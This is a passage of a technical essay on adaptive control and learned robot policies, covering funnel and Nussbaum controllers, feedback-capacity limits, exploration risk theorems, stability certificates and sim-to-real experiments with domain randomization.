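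Engineers have more practical laws of this type. In *funnel control*, the designer chooses a boundary 1/φ(t) within which the error must stay, and the controller computes its gain from the present time and error alone. The gain becomes very large near the boundary. When the sign is unknown, the controller passes the gain through a function that swings between positive and negative, such as N(s) = s sin s. Close to the boundary, it therefore pushes hard in one direction at some error levels and in the opposite direction at others. An error that drifts outward is stopped at a level where the push has the right sign. As the funnel narrows, these levels move inward and force the error to shrink. If the boundary never moved, they would only confine the error, as the proof about memoryless laws implies.

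*Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2020) proves that this works for a large class of nonlinear systems with an unknown sign. To bring the error to zero, the funnel has to narrow to nothing, and the controller then has to multiply a number that grows without limit by one that shrinks to zero. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan consider this of limited practical use and recommend a funnel that stays slightly open, which keeps the error small without removing it. Because the error doesn't have to reach zero, the controller can work without the copy of the outside signals that the internal model principle requires for exact tracking. They illustrate the principle with Mark Twain, who as an apprentice river pilot learned to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one he saw. The funnel controller has no such internal model and responds only to what it currently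 measures.

A rapidly oscillating push is another solution that needs nothing but a clock. Abdelgalil and Poveda (2024), in *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions*, credit the approach to Alexander Scheinker and Miroslav Krstić. For dx/dt = ax + bu, one such law is

u = √ω·cos(ωt + cx²),

with a very high frequency ω. The push shakes x back and forth, and because the timing of the shaking depends on x², its effects don't quite cancel. On average, x follows

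dx/dt ≈ (a − cb²)x.

The gain b enters once through the shaking and again through the effect of the shaking on the timing, so it appears squared and its sign has no effect. With a = 1 and c = 2, x decays roughly like e^(−t) for both b = 1 and b = −1. The law still works if the sign changes during the run, whereas Nussbaum's method can perform poorly in that case. However, the law needs large, fast pushes, and it brings x close to zero but does not hold it exactly there.

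Sometimes a controller does not need to probe for the right sign, because the system itself supplies the sign changes. In *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025) construct a system in which the action u enters as u·sin(ln(1 + |u|)), which changes sign repeatedly as u grows. A funnel law and the same law with its sign reversed both bring the state to zero.

These laws respond differently to the same x at different times, but only because of the clock, which runs the same way in every environment. By the definition used here, they don't adapt. The unknown sign therefore rules out only time-invariant memoryless laws, and some of the remaining laws don't adapt either. Coping with a reversed motor shows that a system has learned about the motor only if a clock has been ruled out as the explanation.

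### Why unseen environments hide information

In machine learning, the family of dynamics is usually the set of environments consistent with the policy's training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this makes memory useful even when the policy can see everything relevant. They imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo, where a map at the entrance shows their location. The robot learns to read the maps in the training zoos perfectly, but it may misread the map in a new zoo. Looking through the windows finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, so it is the better strategy if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. But training favors using the map, because the map always works there.

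The map contains the full answer, so a policy that could read every map would need no memory. Ghosh and colleagues model the robot's ignorance by supposing that each new episode uses an environment drawn at random from those compatible with the training data, and that the policy isn't told which. They call this an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observed Markov decision process whose hidden state comes from lack of knowledge. They prove that a policy's expected score in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected score in the new environment, provided the probabilities assigned to the candidate environments are right. This applies the earlier method of belief states for an unknown gain to whatever training leaves undecided.

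One experiment used pictures of clothing. The policy guesses the label of a picture, loses a point if it is wrong, and tries again on the same picture, up to 20 times. A standard learning algorithm trained the policy on 10,000 pictures. When the policy misclassified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label at every step, as a deterministic memoryless policy must. A variant that guessed at random after its first mistake did better on new pictures, and so did one that worked by elimination, although all three did equally well in training.

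Suppose only two labels are possible for a picture, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The formulas that Ghosh and colleagues derive then give:

| Policy | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|
| Always the likelier label, stopping after 20 guesses | 4 |
| At random, with probabilities 80% and 20% | 1 |
| At random, in proportion to the square roots of 80% and 20% | 0.8 |
| The likelier label first, then the other | 0.2 |

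The square-root rule is the best memoryless policy. It chooses the less likely label a third of the time, so that it doesn't get stuck for too long when that label is correct. The elimination policy, which needs memory, is four times better. Memory guarantees success where a deterministic memoryless policy might never succeed, but it only reduces the number of guesses compared with a random memoryless policy.

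Chance can replace memory here because a failed attempt does little harm and leaves the policy where it started. The same is true in another of their examples, where a branching path has its exit at either the far left or the far right and a wrong ending sends the policy back to the beginning. A memoryless policy that chooses a side at random and then keeps to it needs two attempts on average, while one that remembers which side it has tried needs one and a half. It matters where the policy randomizes, however. With ten branchings, a policy that chooses at random at every one finds the exit on average once in 1,024 attempts.

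Choosing actions at random is a poor substitute for memory when mistakes are heavily penalized. Ghosh and colleagues consider two equally likely environments with three actions. One action always scores 0. Of the other two, one scores 1 and the other −2, and which is which depends on the environment. The best memoryless policy always takes the action that scores 0, although that action isn't best in either environment. A policy with memory can try one of the other actions once, scoring −0.5 on average, and then score 1 at every later step, so its advantage grows without limit as the run gets longer.

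### Memory in domain randomization

*Domain randomization* is a way of training robots in simulation. The simulator draws new values for friction, mass and other properties in each episode, and the policy has to do well on average without access to those values. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds on the *sim-to-real gap*, which is the trained policy's regret in the real environment.

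Their assumptions are generous. The simulator offers M environments with equal probability, and one of them is exactly the real one. Training finds the best possible policy for the average, and that policy may use the whole history of the episode. Finally, in every environment some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, which excludes irreversible mistakes. For an episode of H steps, the gap is then at most a constant times

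D·√(M³·H·log(MH)).

Ignoring the logarithm, making an episode four times as long at most doubles the bound, so the bound on the loss per step falls by at least half. If any two environments also differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only like a power of log H, because the policy can identify the environment early and then act optimally for it. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, no policy, with or without memory, can avoid a gap of order √(DMH) in the worst case.

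The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler one, so it doesn't require knowing what the trained policy does. The simpler policy discards candidate environments as evidence against them accumulates, and its shortfall is at most some amount C in each environment. The trained policy has the best average performance across the M environments, so its shortfalls add up to at most MC. None of them is negative, so its shortfall in the real environment is at most MC.

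Chen and colleagues say that without memory the worst-case gap grows in proportion to H. Their theorems are about policies with memory, but a small example proves the claim. Suppose a robot has two buttons and scores 1 for each step it spends in a good place and 0 for each step in a bad place. In environment A, the left button always leads to the good place and the right button to the bad one. In environment B, the buttons are swapped. Imagine running the same memoryless policy in both environments at once, with the same random numbers and the same clock. Whenever the robot is in the good place in both, it presses the same button in both, and that button leads to the good place in only one of them. So over any two successive steps, it scores at most three of the four points available across the two environments. In at least one environment, it must therefore lose about a quarter of the points,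 however long the episode lasts. A policy with memory can press the left button once, see where it leads, and lose at most one point in total.

This is a difference in kind, and it covers a wider class of policies than the reversed-motor result because it includes memoryless policies with a clock and random choices. A clock doesn't help them here because reaching the good place erases the evidence of which button led there.

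The bounds depend on the assumption that no mistake is irreversible. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the policy must choose one of M doors at the start, with no information and no way back, and only one door leads to any reward. Memory doesn't help here, and the gap again grows in proportion to H. The one-number system with limited pushes also violates the assumption, since x can't return from beyond 1, so the bounds don't apply to it. The delay formula applies instead, and it shows that the basin shrinks as the controller takes longer to identify the dynamics.

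A policy with memory may also have no reason to use it. In another of their examples, a safe action scores ½ on average at every step. A second action scores 1 in one environment and between 0 and ¼ in all the others. With 1,000 steps and 4,005 environments, trying the second action once loses at least ¼ of a point in each of 4,004 environments, for a total of more than 1,000 points. The policy could gain at most 500 points in the remaining environment. The policy with the best average therefore never tries the second action, and if the real environment is the exception, it scores only half of what it could have. *Offline domain randomization*, the subject of *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), uses recorded data from the real system to decide which environments to simulate most often. That could give the policy a reason to try the second action, but only if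 somebody tried it while recording the data.

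## How large a family of dynamics any controller can handle

A controller with memory can handle some families of dynamics that no fixed reaction can, but no amount of memory is enough for every family. Several theorems set limits that hold for controllers of any design, so these limits apply to Flint's definition whether one enlarges the state or restates the definition over a class of environments.

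### What a fully informed controller could do

The simplest limit comes from the environments themselves. In the system dx/dt = x + bu, with u between −1 and 1, no controller, even one that knows b, can bring x back to zero when |x| starts at or above |b|.

More generally, let K(b) be the set of starts from which some controller that knows b would succeed. The basin B(π, b) of any policy π lies inside K(b), so the common basin lies inside the intersection of the sets K(b), and the average basin size is at most the average size of K(b). For gains of either sign with sizes between 0.6 and 2, these limits are half-widths of 0.6 for the common basin and 1.3 for the average. The one-bit controller reached 0.49 and 1.18, so even a perfect learner could improve on it only slightly.

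This limit arises only because u is bounded. If u can be any number, K(b) is the whole line for every nonzero b, and Nussbaum's controller shows that not knowing b need not shrink the common basin. But even with unlimited force and memory, no single controller can handle some families whose members are each easy to control.

### Xie and Guo's threshold

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied a system that moves in steps:

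xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁.

The state x is one number, the action u can be any number, and w is a disturbance whose size has an unknown bound. The controller can use the whole history in any way, but the function f is unknown. If f were known, the action u = −f(x) would leave only the disturbance after one step, from any starting state.

The family F(L) contains every function f that, for each slope L′ greater than L, satisfies

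|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L′·|x − y| + c

with some constant c. So L limits how steeply f can rise or fall over long distances, while c leaves room for jumps. Xie and Guo proved that if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, one feedback law keeps x bounded for every f in the family, every start and every disturbance. If L is at or above that number, then for every law and every start, some f in the family makes x grow without limit. At the threshold, the common basin shrinks from the whole line to nothing.

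The reason is that the controller learns f(x) only by seeing where x goes next, and it has to choose u before then. Suppose x has just moved a distance r beyond all the states visited so far, and the visited range now has length R. (To keep the argument short, ignore the disturbance and the jumps.) The controller knows f at the old end of the range, so f at the new state could be higher or lower than that by as much as Lr. Whatever u is, the two extreme possibilities for the next state are 2Lr apart, and at least one of them is Lr or more from the middle of the range. The controller can do no better than aim for the middle, which is what Xie and Guo's law does. In the worst case, the next excursion beyond the range then has length

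r′ = Lr − R/2,

and if this is negative, x stays inside the range.

| Slope L | Successive excursions, starting from r = 1 and R = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.5, then none |
| 2.5 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.25, 1.75, then none |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without end |

For the excursions to continue forever, the range has to keep growing. If each excursion lengthens it by a fraction s, the formula requires

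L = s + 3/2 + 1/(2s).

The right side is smallest at s = 1/√2, where it equals 3/2 + √2. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, give a full proof along these lines and extend the result to networks whose units share the same unknown f. For these networks, the general threshold is (3/2 + √2) divided by the greatest total influence on any one unit.

Prior knowledge raises the threshold. For example, if f(−x) is known to equal f(x) for every x, each visit gives information about two states, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 4. Acting more often also lets a controller handle a larger family. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes a continuous system dx/dt = f(x) + u whose controller can measure x and change u only once every h units of time. If |f(x)| can be as large as L|x| + c, no control law works when Lh exceeds 7.53,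 but some law works when Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39. Guo leaves open whether any law works between those values.

More state variables make the problem much harder. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that the slope of f has an exact threshold for any number of variables. The threshold lies between 1.4 and 2.91 with two variables, below 1.141 with 100, and below 1.02 with 1,000. When the slope is below 1, the system needs no controller, because f itself pulls distant states inwards. So when a system has many variables and nothing else is known about f, feedback hardly enlarges the family of dynamics under which the state stays bounded. Robots also have many variables, but their designers know a good deal about mechanics, so the families their controllers must handle are far smaller than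 Liu's.

A family with only one unknown number can also be too large for any controller to handle. Guo considers xₜ₊₁ = θf(xₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁, where the controller knows f but not the multiplier θ, and f grows like the power xᵇ. With random noise, some control law keeps x under control if b is less than 4. If b is 4 or more, x has a positive probability of growing faster than exponentially under every law. This happens because noise always leaves a small error in the controller's estimate of θ, and that error is multiplied by about xᵇ when x is large. Without noise, the controller could work out θ exactly and the problem would be trivial. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, found the same limit of 4 for bounded noise.

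### Irreversible mistakes

In Xie and Guo's system, a strong enough push can bring x back from anywhere, so the controller can recover from any single mistake. A controller that burns out its motor while testing a command cannot recover. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that in a wide enough class of environments, an agent that is guaranteed to learn must take potentially fatal risks.

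Their class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. At each step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position with probability 1. The standard is lenient because an agent in an inescapable trap still counts as optimal.

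The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get almost maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. For example, the agent either gets destroyed or eventually stops having any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, even with a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunity left "incapacitated", since a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself, though they note that the word wouldn't suit a chess program. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

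To see why the theorem holds, suppose an agent runs across a motorway ten times and never does so again, although it often has the chance. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one, except that an eleventh crossing brings maximal reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it doesn't cross in the second one either. It falls short of the best possible reward there at every opportunity, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action again and again, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

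Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues made an assumption of this kind in their theorems on domain randomization, and Kosoy's formula excludes universes with traps. Cohen and colleagues worry that this habit has misdirected the field, since an algorithm that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically in environments that aren't ergodic.

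Another response is to give up the guarantee. An agent that maximizes expected reward given its beliefs may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the second action never giving a reward and ¼ to it giving 1 from the start, and discounts rewards by 10% per step. At first, trying the second action is worth at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for leaving it alone. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent then stops exploring permanently. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

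Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. Its safety depends on the mentor not doing anything disastrous. Kosoy earlier proved a stronger result for simpler environments, with a finite number of fully visible states. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor do so, and its total regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

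Narrowing the class of environments would also help. The proof relies on environments that give eternal reward for one more attempt at something that has always gone badly, and these are as contrived as the ones Leike and Hutter used against universal measures of intelligence. If an engineer can rule them out, the agent doesn't need to try everything. The theorem also gives no time limit within which the agent must come to harm. It is a strong reason not to demand optimality in every computable environment, but only weak evidence about what a particular trained system will do.

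### Large families with fragile edges

A controller can handle an enormous family and still fail just outside it. Nussbaum's law, for example, stabilizes dx/dt = bu for every nonzero b. Psillakis (2014), in *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example*, describes what happens when the sensor reports a slightly delayed signal y in place of x, with

dy/dt = M(x − y).

The larger M is, the faster the sensor reading y catches up with x. The controller applies u = k² cos k · y and raises its stored number k according to dk/dt = y². Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith showed that this loop diverges for M above 1, so making the sensor a thousand times faster doesn't stabilize it.

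Holding the gain g = k² cos k fixed suggests why. Without the delay, y shrinks at the rate |bg| if the push has the right sign and grows at the same rate if it has the wrong one. With the delay, a strong push of the right sign makes y oscillate, and the oscillation dies down at the rate M/2 however strong the push is. A strong push of the wrong sign makes y grow at a rate of about √(M|bg|), which increases without limit as the push gets stronger. Because k keeps rising, the push can switch back to the wrong sign before the oscillation has died down.

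Georgiou and Smith's *Remarks on "Robustness analysis of nonlinear feedback systems"* (2001) discusses two adaptive controllers with a robustness margin of zero, which means arbitrarily small changes to the system can destabilize them.

Psillakis repairs Nussbaum's law by replacing k with z = ½y² + λ∫y² dt, with λ a positive constant. The first term lets z fall as well as rise, and in the system without delay z can't get past values where the push is strong and has the right sign. For dx/dt = ax + bu with a positive, Psillakis proves that the law u = z² cos z · y brings x to zero whenever M exceeds a + λ. Even a controller that knows the sign of b and pushes in proportion to y needs M to exceed a, so the repaired law's threshold is higher by only λ.

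Control engineers had met the same kind of trouble about fifteen years before Georgiou and Smith's example. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined a wide class of adaptive algorithms on systems with fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out. Many existing designs became unstable, even on a simple system whose neglected part was fast and stable on its own. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), the same researchers traced the problem to two parts of the adaptive loop that have infinite gain, meaning that they can turn a limited input into an unlimited output.

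The controller u = −kx with dk/dt = x² shows how this can happen. Its gain k grows without limit under a load that approaches 3. Suppose the sensor signal passes through two delays in a row, each with M = 100, which the designer has ignored. For a fixed gain, the loop is then stable only if k is below 2M, or 200. The controller seems to work better the longer it runs for about 310,000 units of time, as the error falls to about 0.015. The gain then passes 200, and x begins to oscillate more and more widely.

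Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, divide the repairs that followed into two groups. Some keep the adaptive law but require command signals that vary enough for the controller to keep learning the parameters. Others change the law, for instance by keeping the stored number within fixed limits. Capping k at 150 in the example keeps the loop stable and leaves a constant error of 0.02. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use such limits to make linear systems robust to unmodelled dynamics from any starting point, provided the controller can measure the whole state.

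However, a cap also makes the original family smaller, since a gain of at most 150 can't stabilize dx/dt = ax + u when a is 150 or more. *Adaptive control and robustness in the gap metric* constructs adaptive controllers with a margin above zero, but finds that the margin may be smaller when there is more parameter uncertainty or when disturbances are larger. Designing for a wider range of parameters may therefore reduce how far the true dynamics can differ from the model.

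### Parameters that change too fast to identify

So far the unknown dynamics have stayed the same while the controller learned about them. Guo gives an exact limit for a case where they don't. The system is

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where Aₜ takes one of two known values, A₁ or A₂, and switches between them with probability p at each step. The controller never sees Aₜ directly. Some law keeps the average of x² bounded if and only if

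(A₂ − A₁)²·p(1 − p) < 1.

When x is large, the controller can infer from the latest step which value has just applied, but it has to act before it can detect whether another switch has occurred. Its best action cancels the expected value of Aₜxₜ, leaving a random error whose average square is x² multiplied by the left side of the condition. If the left side is 1 or more, x² doesn't settle down, however well the controller learns.

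For A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 4, the condition fails when p is between about 0.13 and 0.87, so a switch about every eight steps is already too frequent. At p = 0.95 the system is controllable again, because a controller designed for a switch at every step is usually right. The controller is limited by how unpredictable the switches are, and their frequency matters only through its effect on predictability. If the two values differ by less than 2, the condition holds for every p.

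*Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a 2019 counterexample by Chen, which shows that existing Nussbaum-type functions can fail when a gain has unknown sign and varies over time.

### What a definition can demand

In Xie and Guo's system with L = 3, a controller given f succeeds from every start, yet the common basin of every law is empty. Regret against informed controllers is unhelpful here because every law has some f under which its regret is as bad as possible. Comparing a controller with the best that any single controller could do across the same family would be more informative. If a definition requires success in every member, the family must also be restricted so that success is possible, by limiting how steep the unknown functions are, how unpredictably the parameters change, and how many fatal mistakes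 the environments contain. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this difficulty because it adds up partial successes instead of requiring success everywhere.

Weighting the environments may soften some of these limits. The function that defeats a law at L = 3 is tailored to that law, and no single function defeats every law. A law's probable basin could therefore be large even though the common basin is empty, depending on how much weight the functions that defeat it receive. Weights don't remove the limit in Guo's example with the unknown multiplier θ, where θ is already random and every law still has some chance of failing once b reaches 4.

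The fragile controllers suggest a use for Flint's phrase "despite perturbations", which Kosoy considered redundant. A definition over a family could require success to continue when each member's dynamics change slightly, even if the change takes them outside the family. Nussbaum's law succeeds for every nonzero b but fails this requirement, because a very small sensor delay is enough to make it diverge.

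## What trained policies do when the physics changes

A mathematician can analyse the controllers in the theorems above from their equations. A trained neural network usually has too many weights for that, so researchers mostly test it by running it under changed physics and counting successes.

### Measuring one basin for each set of physics

The direct method is to run the policy from every combination of starting state and parameter value on a grid and record whether it reaches the target. For the one-number system, 41 starts from −2 to 2 and 15 gains from 0.6 to 2 take 615 runs, and a plot of the successes would show the wedge |x| < b. The successful starts for each gain form its basin, and the common, probable and average basins can be computed from these.

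Grids quickly become too large. Four state variables with 20 values each make 160,000 starts for every parameter value. One robot-arm simulator described below has 95 random physical parameters, and trying two values of each would take about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations. Researchers therefore usually draw starts and parameters at random and report the share of successes. This share estimates the average basin, weighted by the sampling probabilities. A thousand runs estimate it to within about three percentage points, however many variables there are, but they reveal much less about the common basin. Even if all thousand succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, and the runs would not show which physics causes the failures.

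*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) measures how a policy's basin depends on the physics used in training and testing. Each policy is a small memoryless network that balances a pendulum on a motorised cart, using the positions and speeds of both to set the motor's voltage. Xu and Tran trained one policy on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and another on a simplified linear model without friction, then simulated both from 80,979 starts.

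| Policy trained on | Tested on | Starts stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | Simplified model | 26,583 (33%) |
| Simplified model | Detailed model | 16,318 (20%) |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 (57%) |

The first two rows test the same policy under different dynamics, and its successes fall by 39% when the physics changes. The third row differs from the second in how the policy was trained. Xu and Tran don't report how the policy trained on the detailed model performs on the simplified one, so the table doesn't show whether that policy performs well on both.

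A start counted as stabilised if the pendulum was within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of upright in the final second of a 40-second run and the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre of its track throughout. Forty seconds is long enough to include slow recoveries, so the share of starts stabilised measures the width of the basin rather than the speed of return.

The three shares do not estimate the basin's volume, because they depend on where the starts were sampled. After a first round of 5,000 random starts, Xu and Tran added new ones in widening neighbourhoods around earlier successes. In the one-number system with b = 1, sampling between −2 and 2 gives a success rate of 50%, while sampling between −1.25 and 1.25 gives 80% for the same basin. The three shares can be compared with each other because they use the same starts, but even this comparison favours whichever policy produced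 most of the early successes.

The laboratory results support the same conclusion. The policy trained on the simplified model failed in three of five runs on the real cart, and in the other two the cart and pendulum shook continually. The policy trained on the detailed model kept the pendulum upright and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

A success rate also doesn't show where failed runs end up. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) treat the policy and its environment as one closed loop, as Flint does, and map where runs from many random starts end. They then restart the system from each crowded place outside the goal and count how often it escapes. For a ready-made policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, the map shows two large regions where runs get stuck. The peaks in the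 density of final states outside the landing pad add up to 3.9 times the peak on it. Nasir and Zenati kept the physics fixed and looked at a two-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional state space. Repeating the map at different engine strengths would show the strength at which such a trap first appears.

### Why a stability certificate depends on the parameters

Sampling always leaves gaps between the samples. A *Lyapunov function* can close them. It is a quantity V, like the one in the proof about headphones, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory in some region around the target. For the one-number system under the rule −sign x, V = ½x² works, because

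dV/dt = x·(x − b·sign x) = −|x|·(b − |x|),

which is negative whenever |x| is above zero and below b.

This rate contains b because it comes from the dynamics. Suppose an engineer checks it at b = 1 and certifies all starts within 0.9 of zero. If the gain drops to 0.8, V rises at every point between 0.8 and 0.9, so part of the certificate is now false. A certificate limited to starts within 0.5 of zero has more margin and stays valid for every gain above 0.5. If the motor is reversed, V rises everywhere except at zero, and both certificates fail.

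*Learning to Adapt* (Cao, Shen and Quan, 2026) proves a general version of this, in which a certificate survives any change in the dynamics that pushes V up by less than the margin by which it was falling. For larger changes, the method retrains three networks, which learn V, its rate of change, and the controller, from a shared set of starting weights. To find these weights, it trains copies of the networks on systems with different parameters and repeatedly moves the starting weights towards the average of the trained copies. A few further updates should then fit the networks to a new system.

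Cao and colleagues trained on inverted pendulums with masses from 0.5 to 2 and damping from 0.2 to 0.8. On a pendulum outside these ranges, with a mass of 3 and damping of 1, the prepared networks achieved stable control after five rounds of updates. Networks without the preparation had not matched them after 20. The pendulum's estimated basin and its convergence time are reported separately, and both improve. They also test a drone at 1.5 times its normal mass and describe this as outside the training distribution, but the training masses varied by up to 50%, so it lies at the edge. The certificate is approximate because training penalises a rising V only at sampled states.

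*LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) avoids retraining by making the certificate depend on recent data. It uses two transformers, the type of network behind language models. Both take as input a short list of states observed in the new system, together with the states that followed them. One network predicts the next state and the other computes V. If the predicted next state doesn't lower V enough, the method shrinks the prediction until it does. On pendulums with randomly drawn length, damping and gravity, the average error was 0.004, compared with 0.018 for a transformer trained only to predict.

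The guarantee covers the learned model, and Jena and colleagues assume that every real system in the family is already stable. Their method would produce a model that converges even if the data came from a system that diverges, so it can't be used to detect that a change in the physics has made the system unstable.

A certificate can also cover a much smaller region than the true basin of attraction. In Nasir and Zenati's pendulum simulations, the policy reaches the upright position from every starting point they tested. But for their bound to guarantee that two runs end within 0.05 of each other, the starting points must differ by less than 0.00000003.

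### Telling adaptation from robustness

An experimenter can test whether a successful policy adapts or is merely robust by erasing its memory during a run, limiting how much history it receives, changing the physics midway, or comparing it with a memoryless policy that had the same training. Each test can mislead on its own.

An erasure test can miss real adaptation, as the one-bit controller shows. With the motor reversed, resetting the controller's bit to +1 nearly doubles the time it takes to get from 0.3 to zero. With the normal wiring, the same reset has no effect because +1 is already correct. To detect the adaptation, the test must include physics for which the memory's initial value is wrong. The test can also give a false positive, since a network may be using its memory to estimate its speed or track its progress through a task.

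Swapping a policy's memories is more informative than erasing them. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, swap the memories of a robot that takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. They prepare two histories that end in exactly the same camera image and joint readings, then give the policy each memory in turn. With one policy, swapping the memories changed the action in all 64 pairs of histories, but the policy reliably chose the right tray in only 20. The same design could test memory of the physics instead of the task. A tester could give a walking policy one memory from a heavy robot and one from a light robot at the same observation, then try each resulting action on both robots.

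Limiting how much history a policy can read helps to identify what it uses its memory for. A few hundredths of a second are enough to estimate a speed, so if a policy performs worse with one second of history than with ten, it is probably using the other nine seconds to learn about its body or its surroundings.

If the physics changes midway through a run, an adapting policy should get worse and then improve, while a merely robust one should stay at its new level of performance. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a design suited to testing this. It runs each task twice with identical actions up to a certain moment, then changes something in only one of the runs. Its changes affect the scene, for instance by adding clutter or blocking a path, but not the physics.

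Another problem is that most studies give the policy a time limit, which mixes up the width of the basin with the speed of return. In the one-number system, the rule −sign x can reach zero within a time T only from starts closer than

b·(1 − e^(−T)).

With b = 1, the true basin extends to 1, but the measured basin extends to 0.63 with a time limit of one unit and to 0.95 with a limit of three. A higher success rate under a single time limit could therefore mean that the policy now recovers from more starting points, or that it recovers faster from the same ones.

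### Randomized physics with and without memory

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison with memoryless policies in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their robot arm pushes a puck to a random spot on a table. They trained most of their policies with domain randomization, drawing new values for 95 parameters in each simulated episode. Among these, link masses ranged from a quarter to four times their normal values, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times.

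| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, fixed physics in training | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Memoryless, randomized physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Eight past steps as input, randomized physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Recurrent, randomized physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |

In simulation, where the test physics came from the training ranges, randomized training accounts for 32 of the 40 points between the first and last rows, and memory for 8. Most of the improvement is therefore robustness that needs no adaptation. Memory seems to matter more on the real arm, but there were few trials. The recurrent policy succeeded in about 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless one in 8 of 12. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in the recurrent policy's favour would occur by chance about one time in ten.

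Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, and the recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials. The wide range of friction used in training may well have covered the slippery packet, but none of the training parameters described its shifting contents. An episode counted as a success if it ended with the puck at the target, so the results don't distinguish a wider basin of attraction from a faster return to the target.

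Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, questioned whether randomized training is needed. They trained memoryless policies for a four-legged robot, the Laikago, in a simulator with fixed physics, and the policies made the real robot walk without further training. While trotting, the real robot carried an extra 10 kilograms and coped with a 16-millisecond delay, neither of which was part of the training.

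Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings. With other choices of sensor inputs or motor stiffness, their policies failed to transfer, and randomization alone didn't always help. They also found that randomizing parameters that don't matter can make a policy cautious without making it much more robust. They count a trial as successful if the robot stays up for more than ten seconds, whether or not it follows the commanded speed.

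The policies had some help from memory outside the network. A filter estimated the body's velocity from past sensor readings, and a clock signal set the rhythm of the steps. Neither counts as adaptation by the criteria given earlier. The experiment therefore shows that survival under new physics is not necessarily a sign of learning.

*Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) took the opposite approach with the same model of robot, adapting its policies through a small number of trials on the physical machine. These policies contain a compact code for the dynamics, and training limits how much information the code can carry. Adjusting that limit trades robustness against adaptability, so designers may have to balance the two.

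In 2021 Ashish Kumar and colleagues published Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for legged robots that also uses a compact code but infers it from recent history while the robot walks. *RoboAda* groups it with methods that train across the same variation they later have to identify. These methods stay inside the training range by design.

### The Rubik's cube hand

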